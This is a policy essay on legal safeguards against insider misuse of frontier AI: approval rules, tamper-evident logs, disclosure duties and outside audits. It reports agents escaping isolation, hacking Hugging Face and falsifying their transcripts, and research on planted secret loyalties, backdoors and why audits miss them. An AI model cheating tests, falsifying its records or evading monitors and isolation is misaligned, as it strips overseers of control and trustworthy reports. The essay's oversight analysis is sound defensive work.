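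Sampling might make it practical to review training data. Anthropic tried checking a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against Claude's constitution. It no longer does so routinely, because the check found nothing that its existing reviews were missing. Those reviews may be good, but a sample could also easily miss a small, deliberately hidden set of examples, so the result is weak evidence about secret loyalties.

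Accounts differ on how burdensome stricter security is for AI developers. In 2025 Anthropic said that its extra code reviews did not significantly reduce engineering speed. RAND's experts disagreed about whether developers could cut access to the weights to a few dozen people without serious harm to research. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that stricter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Much of that work restricted what models could do while running code or using tools, and it followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's report is therefore weak evidence of the burden of requiring a second person's approval.

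Requiring approval for each copy of the weights would probably add little expense or delay, because few people need to make one. Most of the expense and delay would come from approving training runs, and developers will have the best case for exemptions there.

### Could AI agents act as approvers?

AI reviewers could reduce this burden. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest which access role an employee needed, and people checked its suggestions. An AI reviewer can read every line of every request, and it has no salary or career for an executive to threaten.

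If an AI model serves as an approver, whoever controls the model also controls its approvals. A chief executive could have staff change its instructions or replace it with a version that approves his requests. A model that already has a secret loyalty might approve a training run that passes the loyalty on to another model. Two copies of one model are also a poor substitute for two people, because they tend to answer the same request alike. If one copy would approve a cleverly worded request 10% of the time, the chance that both would approve it is closer to 10% than to the 1% expected if their answers were independent.

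A sensible compromise would let AI systems block a request or refer it to a person, but would not let them count as either of the two approvers. Developers could then use as many AI reviewers as they liked without replacing the human approvers. These approvers would still have to read the difficult requests themselves, and they may do so less carefully once they get used to the AI being right.

### How much belongs in the statute

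Technical rules become outdated, and AI security is changing quickly. RAND suggested limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights, so that copying a very large model would take impractically long. It warned that the limit would stop working if much smaller models became dangerous. A statute that had fixed the limit in 2024 might by now protect the wrong models or obstruct harmless work. RAND itself said its security levels were not a standard.

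The model clause is meant to put only the durable parts into law, which are the covered actions, the independent approver and the ban on overrides. A regulator could decide what counts as a guardrail-free version, how approvers prove their identity and which research runs are exempt, and could update those rules without a new statute. But companies could lobby over those rules, and a friendly regulator might exempt nearly everything. Legislators could limit that risk by forbidding any exemption for a named person or office.

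Such a clause would also help clarify what "unauthorized" means, which is a problem throughout existing law. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) would make "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of weights a critical safety incident, without SB 53's condition that somebody be hurt. A chief executive could still say he had authorised the change himself. If a statute required two approvals, one of them from a person he doesn't control, his order alone would not be enough to authorise it. If he bypassed the approval process, prosecutors would have a better argument under computer-crime law. The engineer who objected in the private-access case, or an AI agent trained to follow the law, could refuse because the access was illegal.

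## What records must a developer keep, and who must see them?

Approval rules don't prevent misuse when an action needs no approval, such as assigning agents to a project, or when approvers agree to something they should have refused. In either case, anyone investigating afterwards depends on the company's records. US law requires stockbrokers to keep records in a form that their executives cannot erase without being detected. None of the American frontier-AI statutes requires this for records of how a developer uses its models internally.

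### Which records would reveal each case

No single record would reveal all three test cases. The table shows what four kinds of record could tell an investigator.

| Record | Private access | Hidden loyalty | Redirected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs of internal models | Would show what the chief executive asked, but he has had this record switched off | Little, unless somebody happens to trigger the loyalty | What the agents did, if anyone reads it |
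| Training runs and their data | Nothing | The added material and who added it | Nothing, unless the agents train models |
| Access to weights, and changes to permissions and logs | Who set up the unlogged access, and when | Who started or changed the run | Little, since his access was ordinary |
| Computing power by person and project | Too little to notice | Too little to notice | A large share going to one executive's projects |

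In the private-access case, a record of changes to settings would be the most useful. Nobody logs the chief executive's conversations with the model, because the head of infrastructure opened an interface to it and left that interface out of the logging system. The record would show that he did this and when. It would not show what the chief executive asked the model, but an investigator would know whom to question.

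In the hidden-loyalty case, the company needs to keep the training data itself, because an entry such as "routine data update, 4,000 examples" would not help anyone find the loyalty. The company should keep the data for as long as the model, or any model descended from it, is in use, since a test good enough to detect the loyalty may not exist until years later.

### What totals of computing power would miss

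Computing power is an attractive thing for a regulator to ask about. Companies can measure it, it exposes no one's conversations, and legislators already use it to decide which models to regulate. But suppose the two engineers plant their loyalty with a fine-tuning run of 10²² operations, in a company whose main training run took 10²⁶:

10²² ÷ 10²⁶ = 1/10,000 = 0.01%

This run would not show up in a report rounded to the nearest 1%. An exact total would be little more help in revealing it, because a large developer may do hundreds of fine-tuning runs of similar size. The engineers may not even need a separate run, since they can add their examples to one the company had already planned.

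In the redirected-agents case, by contrast, suppose the company has 30,000 agents at work, about as many as Anthropic has, and the executive takes 6,000 of them. That is 20% of the total, too much to dismiss as a rounding error. He could still disguise it by splitting the work into 60 projects of 100 agents, each using a third of one per cent of the total. The company therefore has to add up computing power by the person who authorised it as well as by project.

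Such a ledger would give a director or regulator a reason to ask what the agents were doing, and the agents' prompts and outputs could then show whether he did anything wrong. The ledger alone would not prove that he did, since a fifth of the company's agents might be working on its next product.

### Logs that an executive cannot rewrite

An administrator can edit an ordinary log file. An append-only log is kept on storage that lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. This stops most people from altering the log, but whoever runs the storage may be able to turn the restriction off.

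A hash-chained log makes such changes detectable. The software hashes each new entry together with the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, then

h₁ = H(entry₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, entry₂)
h₃ = H(h₂, entry₃)

and so on. If someone alters the first entry, h₁ changes, which changes h₂, which changes every later hash. Anyone who saved the latest hash before the alteration can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches.

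A hash-chained log reveals tampering only if someone has saved an earlier hash to check it against. Otherwise, an executive who controls the machine can alter an entry and recompute every hash after it, leaving a false log that is still consistent. If the company sends the latest hash to an outsider every hour, the executive can rewrite without detection only the entries added since the last hash was sent.

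The hash proves tampering but can't restore deleted entries, so someone outside the executive's control also needs a copy of the log. The company can encrypt the copy and split the key so that the outsider cannot read it alone and the executive cannot destroy it.

None of this helps if the system never writes the entry, as in the private-access case. To prevent that, the server running the model can refuse any request until the logging system confirms that it has recorded the request. The logging system can also add an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, so that a gap shows that someone switched it off.

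### The precedent from stockbrokers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires stockbroking firms, under its Rule 17a-4, to keep their business communications, including internal ones, for at least three years. In 1997 the SEC allowed firms to store their records electronically, provided that nobody could overwrite or erase them. Since 2023 a firm may instead use a system that records every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, so that an examiner can reconstruct the original.

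The rule used to require an outside party to have its own access to a firm's electronic records and to promise regulators in writing that it would hand them over if the firm did not. The 2023 changes let a firm name one of its own executive officers instead, which may suit stockbrokers because their regulators can inspect them regularly. A legislature that adapts the rule for frontier developers should use the older version, because the newer one would give control of the records to one of the people the records are meant to expose.

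The main advantage of such a rule is that a regulator can enforce it without proving any other wrongdoing. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because its staff had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had not kept the messages. The SEC found that managing directors and supervisors who were supposed to enforce the firm's policy on such messages had broken it themselves. It did not have to prove that any of the missing messages concerned a fraud. Under a similar rule for frontier developers, the unlogged access in the private-access case would be a violation in itself, and no one would have to prove the chief executive's purpose.

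A tamper-proof log also preserves false entries, such as the two engineers' "routine" label. Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud collapsed in 2008, ran a registered stockbroking firm and gave SEC examiners invented trading records. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that its staff had never checked his supposed trades with an independent party. For computing power, at least, a regulator can make an independent check by comparing the company's ledger with a cloud provider's bills or with meters in the data centre.

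### What 1,200 agents did without permission

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests how much can happen on a developer's own computers without anyone's approval. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

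The attack is only indirect evidence about misuse by executives, because no insider ordered it and the agents were trying to cheat on their test. But it does show how records can be incomplete. The agents communicated through a shared store of software packages, which nobody had designed for messages. A developer that logs only what people ask its models would have missed those messages.

The agents also tampered with the evidence in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, making it appear in some places that they had run a different command from the one they ran. All of these cases were small in scale. Still, a developer should have the machine record each command automatically rather than rely on the agent's account.

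Tracing responsibility was harder than counting agents because agents assigned work to one another. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy" in which the agent that created the message board passed its work to a successor with more computing power. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had at some point received assignments from that successor, either directly or through other agents. An executive could exploit this by instructing one agent and letting it recruit thousands of others. The ledger would then need to link every assignment to the person who started the chain.

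The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They say their data missed a small part of the activity. They knew that an attack had taken place and roughly when, but a reviewer looking for an executive's private project may not know whether one exists or when it took place.

### Anthropic's plan to watch its own insiders

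Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes a goal called "eyes on everything", which comes close to what a records law might require. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities. It would use AI to search these records for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI.

This goal is nonbinding and was still open in October 2026. Anthropic warns that its roadmap may change, but says it will try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to reach it. It shares an unredacted version of the roadmap with its board, all full-time employees and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of its directors, so many people would notice if management dropped the goal. If Anthropic wrote the goal into its safety framework under SB 53, California could enforce it.

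In the private-access case, if the AI flags the chief executive and the finding goes to a security team that reports to him, the team may be reluctant to pursue it, however good the records are.

### What California and New York learn about internal use

SB 53 already gives the state some information about internal use. Under the text in AGORA, a large developer must summarise "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It must send the summary to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the portal where developers file these summaries confidentially.

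The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and California exempts them from its public records law. The Act lets the state share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but does not mention sharing the summaries. The office must also review incident reports and, from 2027, publish a yearly account of them. It has neither duty for the summaries, so it could legally leave them unread.

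The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in July 2025 as requiring developers to publish these assessments on their websites. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details but had to explain the redactions. By September, legislators had replaced publication with confidential summaries for the state. The committee's September analysis lists this among several changes made to answer the bill's opponents. Protecting trade secrets can't alone justify the change, since the July version already let developers redact them.

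New York will have a similar rule from 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries. Unlike California's Act, New York's expressly lets the office share them with other agencies, including the attorney general. IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, adds in *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* that any schedule other than every three months must be reasonable and requested.

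These summaries concern what a model could do and how the company manages that risk. They need not name the people who are directing the model. An invented developer might send this:

> We assessed our newest model in internal use. It can give expert-level help with some steps in making a biological weapon. Only authorised staff may use the version without safety training. We judge the remaining risk to be low.

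Every sentence of the summary could be true in the private-access case, because the chief executive has authorised his own access. The summary could also be honest in the hidden-loyalty case, because the people who wrote it don't know about the loyalty. In the redirected-agents case, it might accurately describe how well the agents find software flaws without mentioning whose networks they are searching.

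The word "any" weakens the duty further, because the developer only has to summarise the assessments it makes, and its own framework largely determines when it makes them. SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the company reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". A company could argue that one person's private use of a model is not extensive.

A regulator could learn much more from a short appendix to each summary. It might list the ten people who authorised the most computing power, the number of people who can use a guardrail-free model, and every time someone switched off a log. New York's office could try to require one under its power to make regulations.

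### Disclosing what internal models can do

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report about a new model when they "deploy" it, which means making it available to a third party. They don't have to publish one for a model they keep inside the company. The company's executives could then have sole use of a model much stronger than anyone outside suspects.

Stix and colleagues propose to close this gap by having a developer prepare a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety test results, before using the model internally. The developer would share the card with security-cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They suggest that governments could offer better security or access to energy in return. They also propose rules on who may use the most advanced internal systems, based on need and possibly on security clearance.

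The timing would be stricter than Anthropic's recent practice. A goal that Anthropic retired in October 2026 let the officer in charge of its safety policy approve temporary internal use of a new model before the company finished auditing its behaviour, and the company said he "usually will" do so. Early use is convenient for researchers, but someone misusing the model might need only a few weeks.

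In a 2024 essay for *Time*, policy analyst Dean Ball and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo went further and proposed telling the public when a developer first observes a major new capability. That would make exclusive access easier to notice, because journalists and rival companies would know the model existed. The disclosure would also help foreign spies identify which company to steal from. A developer could reduce that risk by publishing a general description of the capability and giving the test results only to the government.

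Either kind of disclosure would reveal that somebody inside the company has an unusual advantage, but not that the chief executive is using it for himself, so capability reports supplement logs but can't replace them.

### Disclosing how a model should behave

Ball and Kokotajlo also proposed that developers disclose the goals they train their models to follow, which a model spec or constitution sets out. No frontier-AI statute in California or New York expressly requires this. Anthropic publishes its constitution and plans to update the public version within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. This includes some internal deployments. Until July 2026, its goal was to update the public version within 90 days of updating the constitution internally. That earlier goal also allowed the company to use additional unpublished guidelines consistent with the constitution.

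A publication duty would affect a chief executive more than the two engineers in the hidden-loyalty case. If he wanted to make it official policy for staff to train the model to favour him, he would have to publish that policy or keep a second, secret document. The secret document would be evidence of concealment, and an employee asked to follow it would know that something was wrong. The engineers never wrote their aim into any official document, so publication would not expose them, but it would give testers a standard to compare the model's behaviour with.

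The duty should cover internal models too. Otherwise a company could publish a constitution for its customers' model while its research agents followed different rules. Anthropic's retired goal of checking training data against the constitution applied at first to its main models, and the company planned to extend it to internal models used for important work. For a model without guardrails, the document could be very short, but it should state which refusals the company has removed and who may use the model.

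### Trade secrets, security and privacy

A competitor could learn a good deal about how a developer builds its models from records of its training data and computing power. A central log would also be an attractive target for spies, since it might contain dangerous model outputs and details of unfixed software flaws. Anthropic redacts parts of its public roadmap partly to avoid revealing its protections to attackers.

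These are good reasons to limit who can read the records, but they don't justify keeping none. The public could get behaviour documents and general descriptions of capabilities. A regulator could receive figures on computing power and a list of changes to permissions. An outside custodian could hold an encrypted copy of everything else, which investigators or auditors could open only for a stated reason.

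Protecting employees' privacy is a harder problem. People ask AI models about their health or their chances of finding another job, and an engineer might use one to draft a complaint about the chief executive. A chief executive with access to a complete log could identify the engineer before the complaint was submitted. European law limits such monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee dismissed over personal messages at work, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether his employer had warned him about the monitoring.

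A company can reduce the harm by telling staff what it records and providing a separate system for personal use. Someone outside management should have to approve access to the contents of the records, and the logging system should record who looked at what. The company can also encrypt each person's messages with a different key and destroy that key when the retention period ends, which makes the messages unreadable but leaves the chain of hashes intact.

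The developer can log the chief executive's conversations with the model even if he uses it to discuss lawsuits, because keeping a record does not mean disclosing it. Stockbroking firms must keep messages to their lawyers too, and can still object if someone demands to read them. The chief executive's log could be sealed and held only by the custodian.

### Too much to read

Storage is probably the smallest difficulty. If each of 30,000 agents produced ten megabytes of text a day, the total would be 300 gigabytes a day, or about 110 terabytes a year, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. Reading it all would be much harder. At six characters a word, the agents would produce 50 billion words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the company would need more than 400,000 full-time readers.

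AI can read most of these records, but Wijk and colleagues found it unreliable, and it may not recognise misuse that looks like ordinary work. It would be better to start with the short, precise records. Once summarised by software, changes to logs, access to weights and the ledger of computing power might fill a few pages a week, which a person can read. The company would keep the full transcripts to check when something in those pages looks odd.

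### A record-keeping clause

A legislature could adapt the stockbrokers' rule as follows:

> From the start of training, a large frontier developer must record for each frontier model: (a) all prompts and outputs in internal use, and the commands its agents run; (b) the data, code and settings of each training run that contributes to a model in use outside research, and who added or approved them; (c) each access to the weights and each change to a permission or a log; and (d) the computing power each project uses and who authorised it, including where an AI agent passed on that person's instruction. The developer must send a hash of these records every hour, and an encrypted copy every day, to a custodian whom no officer of the developer can instruct or dismiss. For pre-training data, the hash is enough. The developer must keep the records for five years, or for as long as the model or any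 model derived from it is in use, whichever is longer. No one may use a frontier model in a way that leaves no record, and an officer's permission is no defence. Every three months, the developer must send the regulator a summary of the records in (c) and (d).

The fourth paragraph covers the private-access case. The head of infrastructure could refuse the order because it was illegal, and if he obeyed, the missing records would be the violation. The approvers could still let the chief executive use a confidential log, but they could not waive the log altogether.

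In the redirected-agents case, the regulator would see within three months that one executive had authorised a fifth of the company's agents. Three months is a long time if the agents are working on an election, so the board should get the same figures every week.

The clause would help least in the hidden-loyalty case. It would preserve the engineers' examples, with their names attached, where the engineers could not delete them. That might deter them, since they could never be sure that nobody would look. But someone skilled enough to recognise the few thousand examples would have to search for them among many millions.

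## Can outside auditors find a model that secretly serves one person?

Company staff might lack the skill or the time to search a developer's records for signs of misuse, and some would be investigating their own boss. Illinois will therefore require large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The value of these measures depends on what auditors can find, which researchers have tested by planting hidden aims in models and asking other people, or other models, to look for them.

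### What auditors have found in experiments

Developers can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a planted aim. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived safety training. Provoking the bad behaviour and training against it could teach the models to hide it instead.

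In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the known quirks of an automated grader, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the model's aim competed to find it, and three succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. This suggests that auditors need more access than a chat with the model provides, but four teams are a small sample. The training data also included documents that openly described the grader's quirks, and an insider would be unlikely to leave such documents where auditors could find them.

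In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and gave it 56 altered models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and had been trained not to confess it. After each investigation the AI submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58% with the best extra tool, in which a second AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue.

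Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The best tool worked more than 80% of the time on some groups of models and barely helped on others, and a real auditor wouldn't know which kind of model they had. Tools for examining a model's internal workings did worse than the best conversational tools, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%. The investigator sometimes hardly used a tool, or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

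The investigator's task was easier than a real auditor's in one respect, because it started from the premise that something had been planted. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a newer model or a skilled person might do better. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

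The experiment closest to the hidden-loyalty case, reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, does include models with no hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of an openly available model to encourage extreme acts that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations and almost never in others. Five methods of questioning failed to reveal the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When the auditor instead knew the politician's name, between 0% and 17% of the answers revealed the loyalty, depending on the model and the method.

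An auditor can improve the odds of finding a secret loyalty by asking the same question hundreds of times. One who suspects an insider can start with a short list of names, such as the chief executive, the founders and everyone who can change the training data. However, when the examples that taught the loyalty made up a smaller share of the training data, at most about 3% of the model's answers revealed it.

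The unaltered models produced no false alarms when people checked their answers to simple questions. False alarms became common when an automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger and tried hard to provoke the behaviour. The smallest unaltered model then gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for its altered version. In another test of an altered model, 18% of answers pointed to the right politician, but between 4% and 8% pointed to each of four others. An auditor therefore needs to run the same tests on an earlier version of the model, and with other people's names, before accusing anyone.

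### Searching the training data

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each set of training data looked. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven that got the highest rating were planted. When only one in 32 was planted, one of the three that got the highest rating was. Even one correct flag could be enough to start an investigation.

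Planted examples could be much rarer at a frontier developer. Suppose 4,000 of its 40 million examples are planted, or one in 10,000. An auditor who reads 100 at random has a 1% chance of seeing a planted one, and would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. AI could read all 40 million, but in each of those experimental samples it gave the highest rating to two innocent conversations. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the developer's data, the auditor would have to separate at most 4,000 real finds from 800,000 false alarms.

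Records of who added each example would make this search much more practical. If the same 4,000 examples were among 100,000 that the post-training team added by hand, they would make up 4% of the data to search, close to the lowest share in the experiment, and the same error rate would produce fewer than 2,000 false alarms. But Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might write examples that such a monitor would miss.

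A clean audit is therefore some reassurance, but not a great deal. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and that an audit would find it 58% of the time and would never accuse an innocent model. After a clean result, the chance is

(0.05 × 0.42) ÷ (0.05 × 0.42 + 0.95) ≈ 0.022

or about 2%. The 5% is invented, and 58% may be generous for a well-hidden loyalty. A regulator could reasonably lower its estimate of the risk after such an audit, but it shouldn't treat the result as a certificate that the model is safe.

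### What the law would have to let auditors see

Outside evaluators often get less access than the successful teams in the contest had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that they frequently receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is. A statute that used the same word would leave the developer to argue that a chat window is appropriate. It should instead list what auditors may examine:

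- **Weights.** Auditors need every important version, including those in internal use, so that they can compare a suspect model with its predecessor. They also need to feed it raw text and examine its internal workings, which an interface built for customers may not allow.
- **Training data.** This should include the examples and scoring rules from post-training, with the names of the people who added them.
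- **Code history.** Changes to training programs, permissions and logging show who was in a position to alter a model or hide its use.
- **Logs.** The private-access and redirected-agents cases would show up only here. Nobody has altered the model in either case, so an auditor could test it for a year and find nothing wrong.

Auditors also need to question staff without a manager in the room. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company supplied some internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. That access is far better than reading only the public version of the report, but the auditor should also choose which records to examine and take them directly from the logging system, because a guilty executive could select records that hide the evidence.

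One objection is that this makes auditors insiders, who could leak or steal a model themselves. Outsiders also target auditing organisations. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors can reduce the danger by working on the developer's machines, under the same logging and two-person approval as its staff. They rarely need to take away a copy of the weights.

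### Illinois audits the company's own promises

Yearly audits in Illinois start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and must also assess the internal controls that keep the developer in compliance. Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, adds that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

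According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. DLA Piper (2026) says the audit checks compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks. An auditor may not need the model's weights or training data to check that, so the developer may not have to provide them.

Under the invented framework quoted earlier, the chief executive decides who may modify unreleased weights. An auditor would compare the list of people who modified them with the list of people he had authorised. The lists would match even if his own name was on both, and the auditor would report that the company had complied. If the company had instead promised to check all training data for tampering, the auditor could ask for evidence of the checks and might discover that nobody had done them.

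Developers therefore have a reason to promise little in the framework that an auditor will test. The AI newsletter thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate safety policy that it takes more seriously. Illinois could fix part of this problem by requiring the auditor to report whether any officer had used, altered or directed a frontier model outside the controls that apply to other staff. The auditor would then need the access logs regardless of what was in the framework.

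### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, and AB 1405 became law the same day. The two laws set rules for auditors but don't require frontier developers to have their models audited.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must set up a system by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. The company being assessed may pay them at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result, but they must be free of its control. Every year they must report to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and sources of funding. The Act does not require them to report what they found at any particular company.

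A developer might hire one of these organisations anyway, because a court hearing a claim that the developer's model caused harm may take the audit into account, although the audit doesn't settle the case. This gives the developer some incentive to have an audit, but little to have it cover the chief executive's conduct.

AB 1405 is more like a licensing law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the Act covers. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the matter to the attorney general. The auditor must give the audited company a signed report.

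An earlier version of the Act would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final Act forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. Its general ban on relationships that would impair independence may cover some of the worst cases, but an auditor who hopes to join a developer could still write a favorable report and apply after the audit ends. A software industry group gave one reason for caution, complaining that AI auditing is still developing and that audits are expensive, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

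### Evaluators with a desk in the company

Evaluators embedded in a company would see more than an auditor who visits once a year. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

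METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

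Legal privilege complicates the private-access case, because the chief executive says he uses the model to discuss lawsuits. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that staff can't share legal material with the evaluators. His conversations might therefore stay closed to them, but privilege shouldn't stop them from learning that he had an unlogged interface. Evaluators with the same access as the risk team will also miss whatever he has hidden from that team.

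Limited access may also make outside audits less promising in practice. According to thezvi, the companies do not give evaluators the full access of an employee, largely because they have intellectual property to protect.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, one of which would make embedded evaluators compulsory. According to the passage quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the evaluators could come from the government or from private bodies licensed by governments, an arrangement based on bank supervision. Hot Air's summary also lists mandatory testing for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks, but it doesn't list misuse by a company's own leaders.

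| Rule | Who picks and pays | What it covers | Who gets the findings | Executives' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | Compliance with its own framework | The state and the public, with redactions | Only where the framework covers it |
| California SB 813, voluntary | Whoever commissions the audit, usually the developer | Risks of a model or system | The Act sends none to the state | Only if the client includes it |
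| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Whoever commissions the audit | Internal controls and compliance | The audited company | Only if the client includes it |
| Anthropic's pledge, since October 2026 | Anthropic picks METR, which takes no funding from it | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR publishes, with limited redactions | Could count as a risk or incident, but not named |
| Amodei's proposal | Government supplies or licenses the evaluators | Daily work inside the company | Evaluators or regulators, with serious incidents made public | Not named |

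The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

### Would developers choose friendly auditors?

Critics of these arrangements doubt the auditors would be independent. Hot Air, a conservative website, argues that the people qualified to audit AI companies come from the same small movement as Anthropic's founders, so Amodei's plan would put his associates in charge of everyone. Hot Air doesn't show that these ties changed any evaluator's findings, but it is right that the field is small. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams (2026), worry that companies would carry on as dangerously as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

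Financial support can threaten an auditor's independence even without personal ties. METR doesn't take funding from the developers it evaluates, and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Yet *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Much of the analysis also relied on a model from the same family as the one under investigation. METR may have had no practical alternative, but an evaluator that depends on a developer's models will find it harder to risk a conflict with that developer.

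In reply to the worry about sham auditors, supporters can fairly argue that licensing and registries remove auditors who are incompetent or have obvious conflicts of interest, and that an auditor who could lose a licence risks more by writing a dishonest report. But a developer can still look through the registry and pick the most agreeable auditor. California's ban on payment by results doesn't solve this problem either, because an auditor who wants next year's contract already knows which result the client prefers.

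There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors falsely reported far fewer factories as complying with the limits, and the factories then cut their pollution. Rechecking an AI audit would be harder, because a model's loyalty is more difficult to measure than pollution. But a state could copy the random assignment and central funding by charging every large developer a fee and assigning auditors from its own list.

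Bank supervision already works roughly this way. National banks in the United States pay fees to their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but they don't choose the examiners. Anthropic used banks as its comparison when it admitted METR, and Jacob Krell, a security consultant, used the same comparison to criticize the company in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said large banks have teams of resident examiners who rotate, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Rotation would help with independence as well as workload, since evaluators who share an office with the same colleagues for years may come to trust them too much.

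### What outside reviewers have caught

Outside reviewers have so far had the most success finding weaknesses in the systems companies use to monitor their own models. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October it reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee. An executive who wanted to run agents unnoticed could exploit the same weaknesses.

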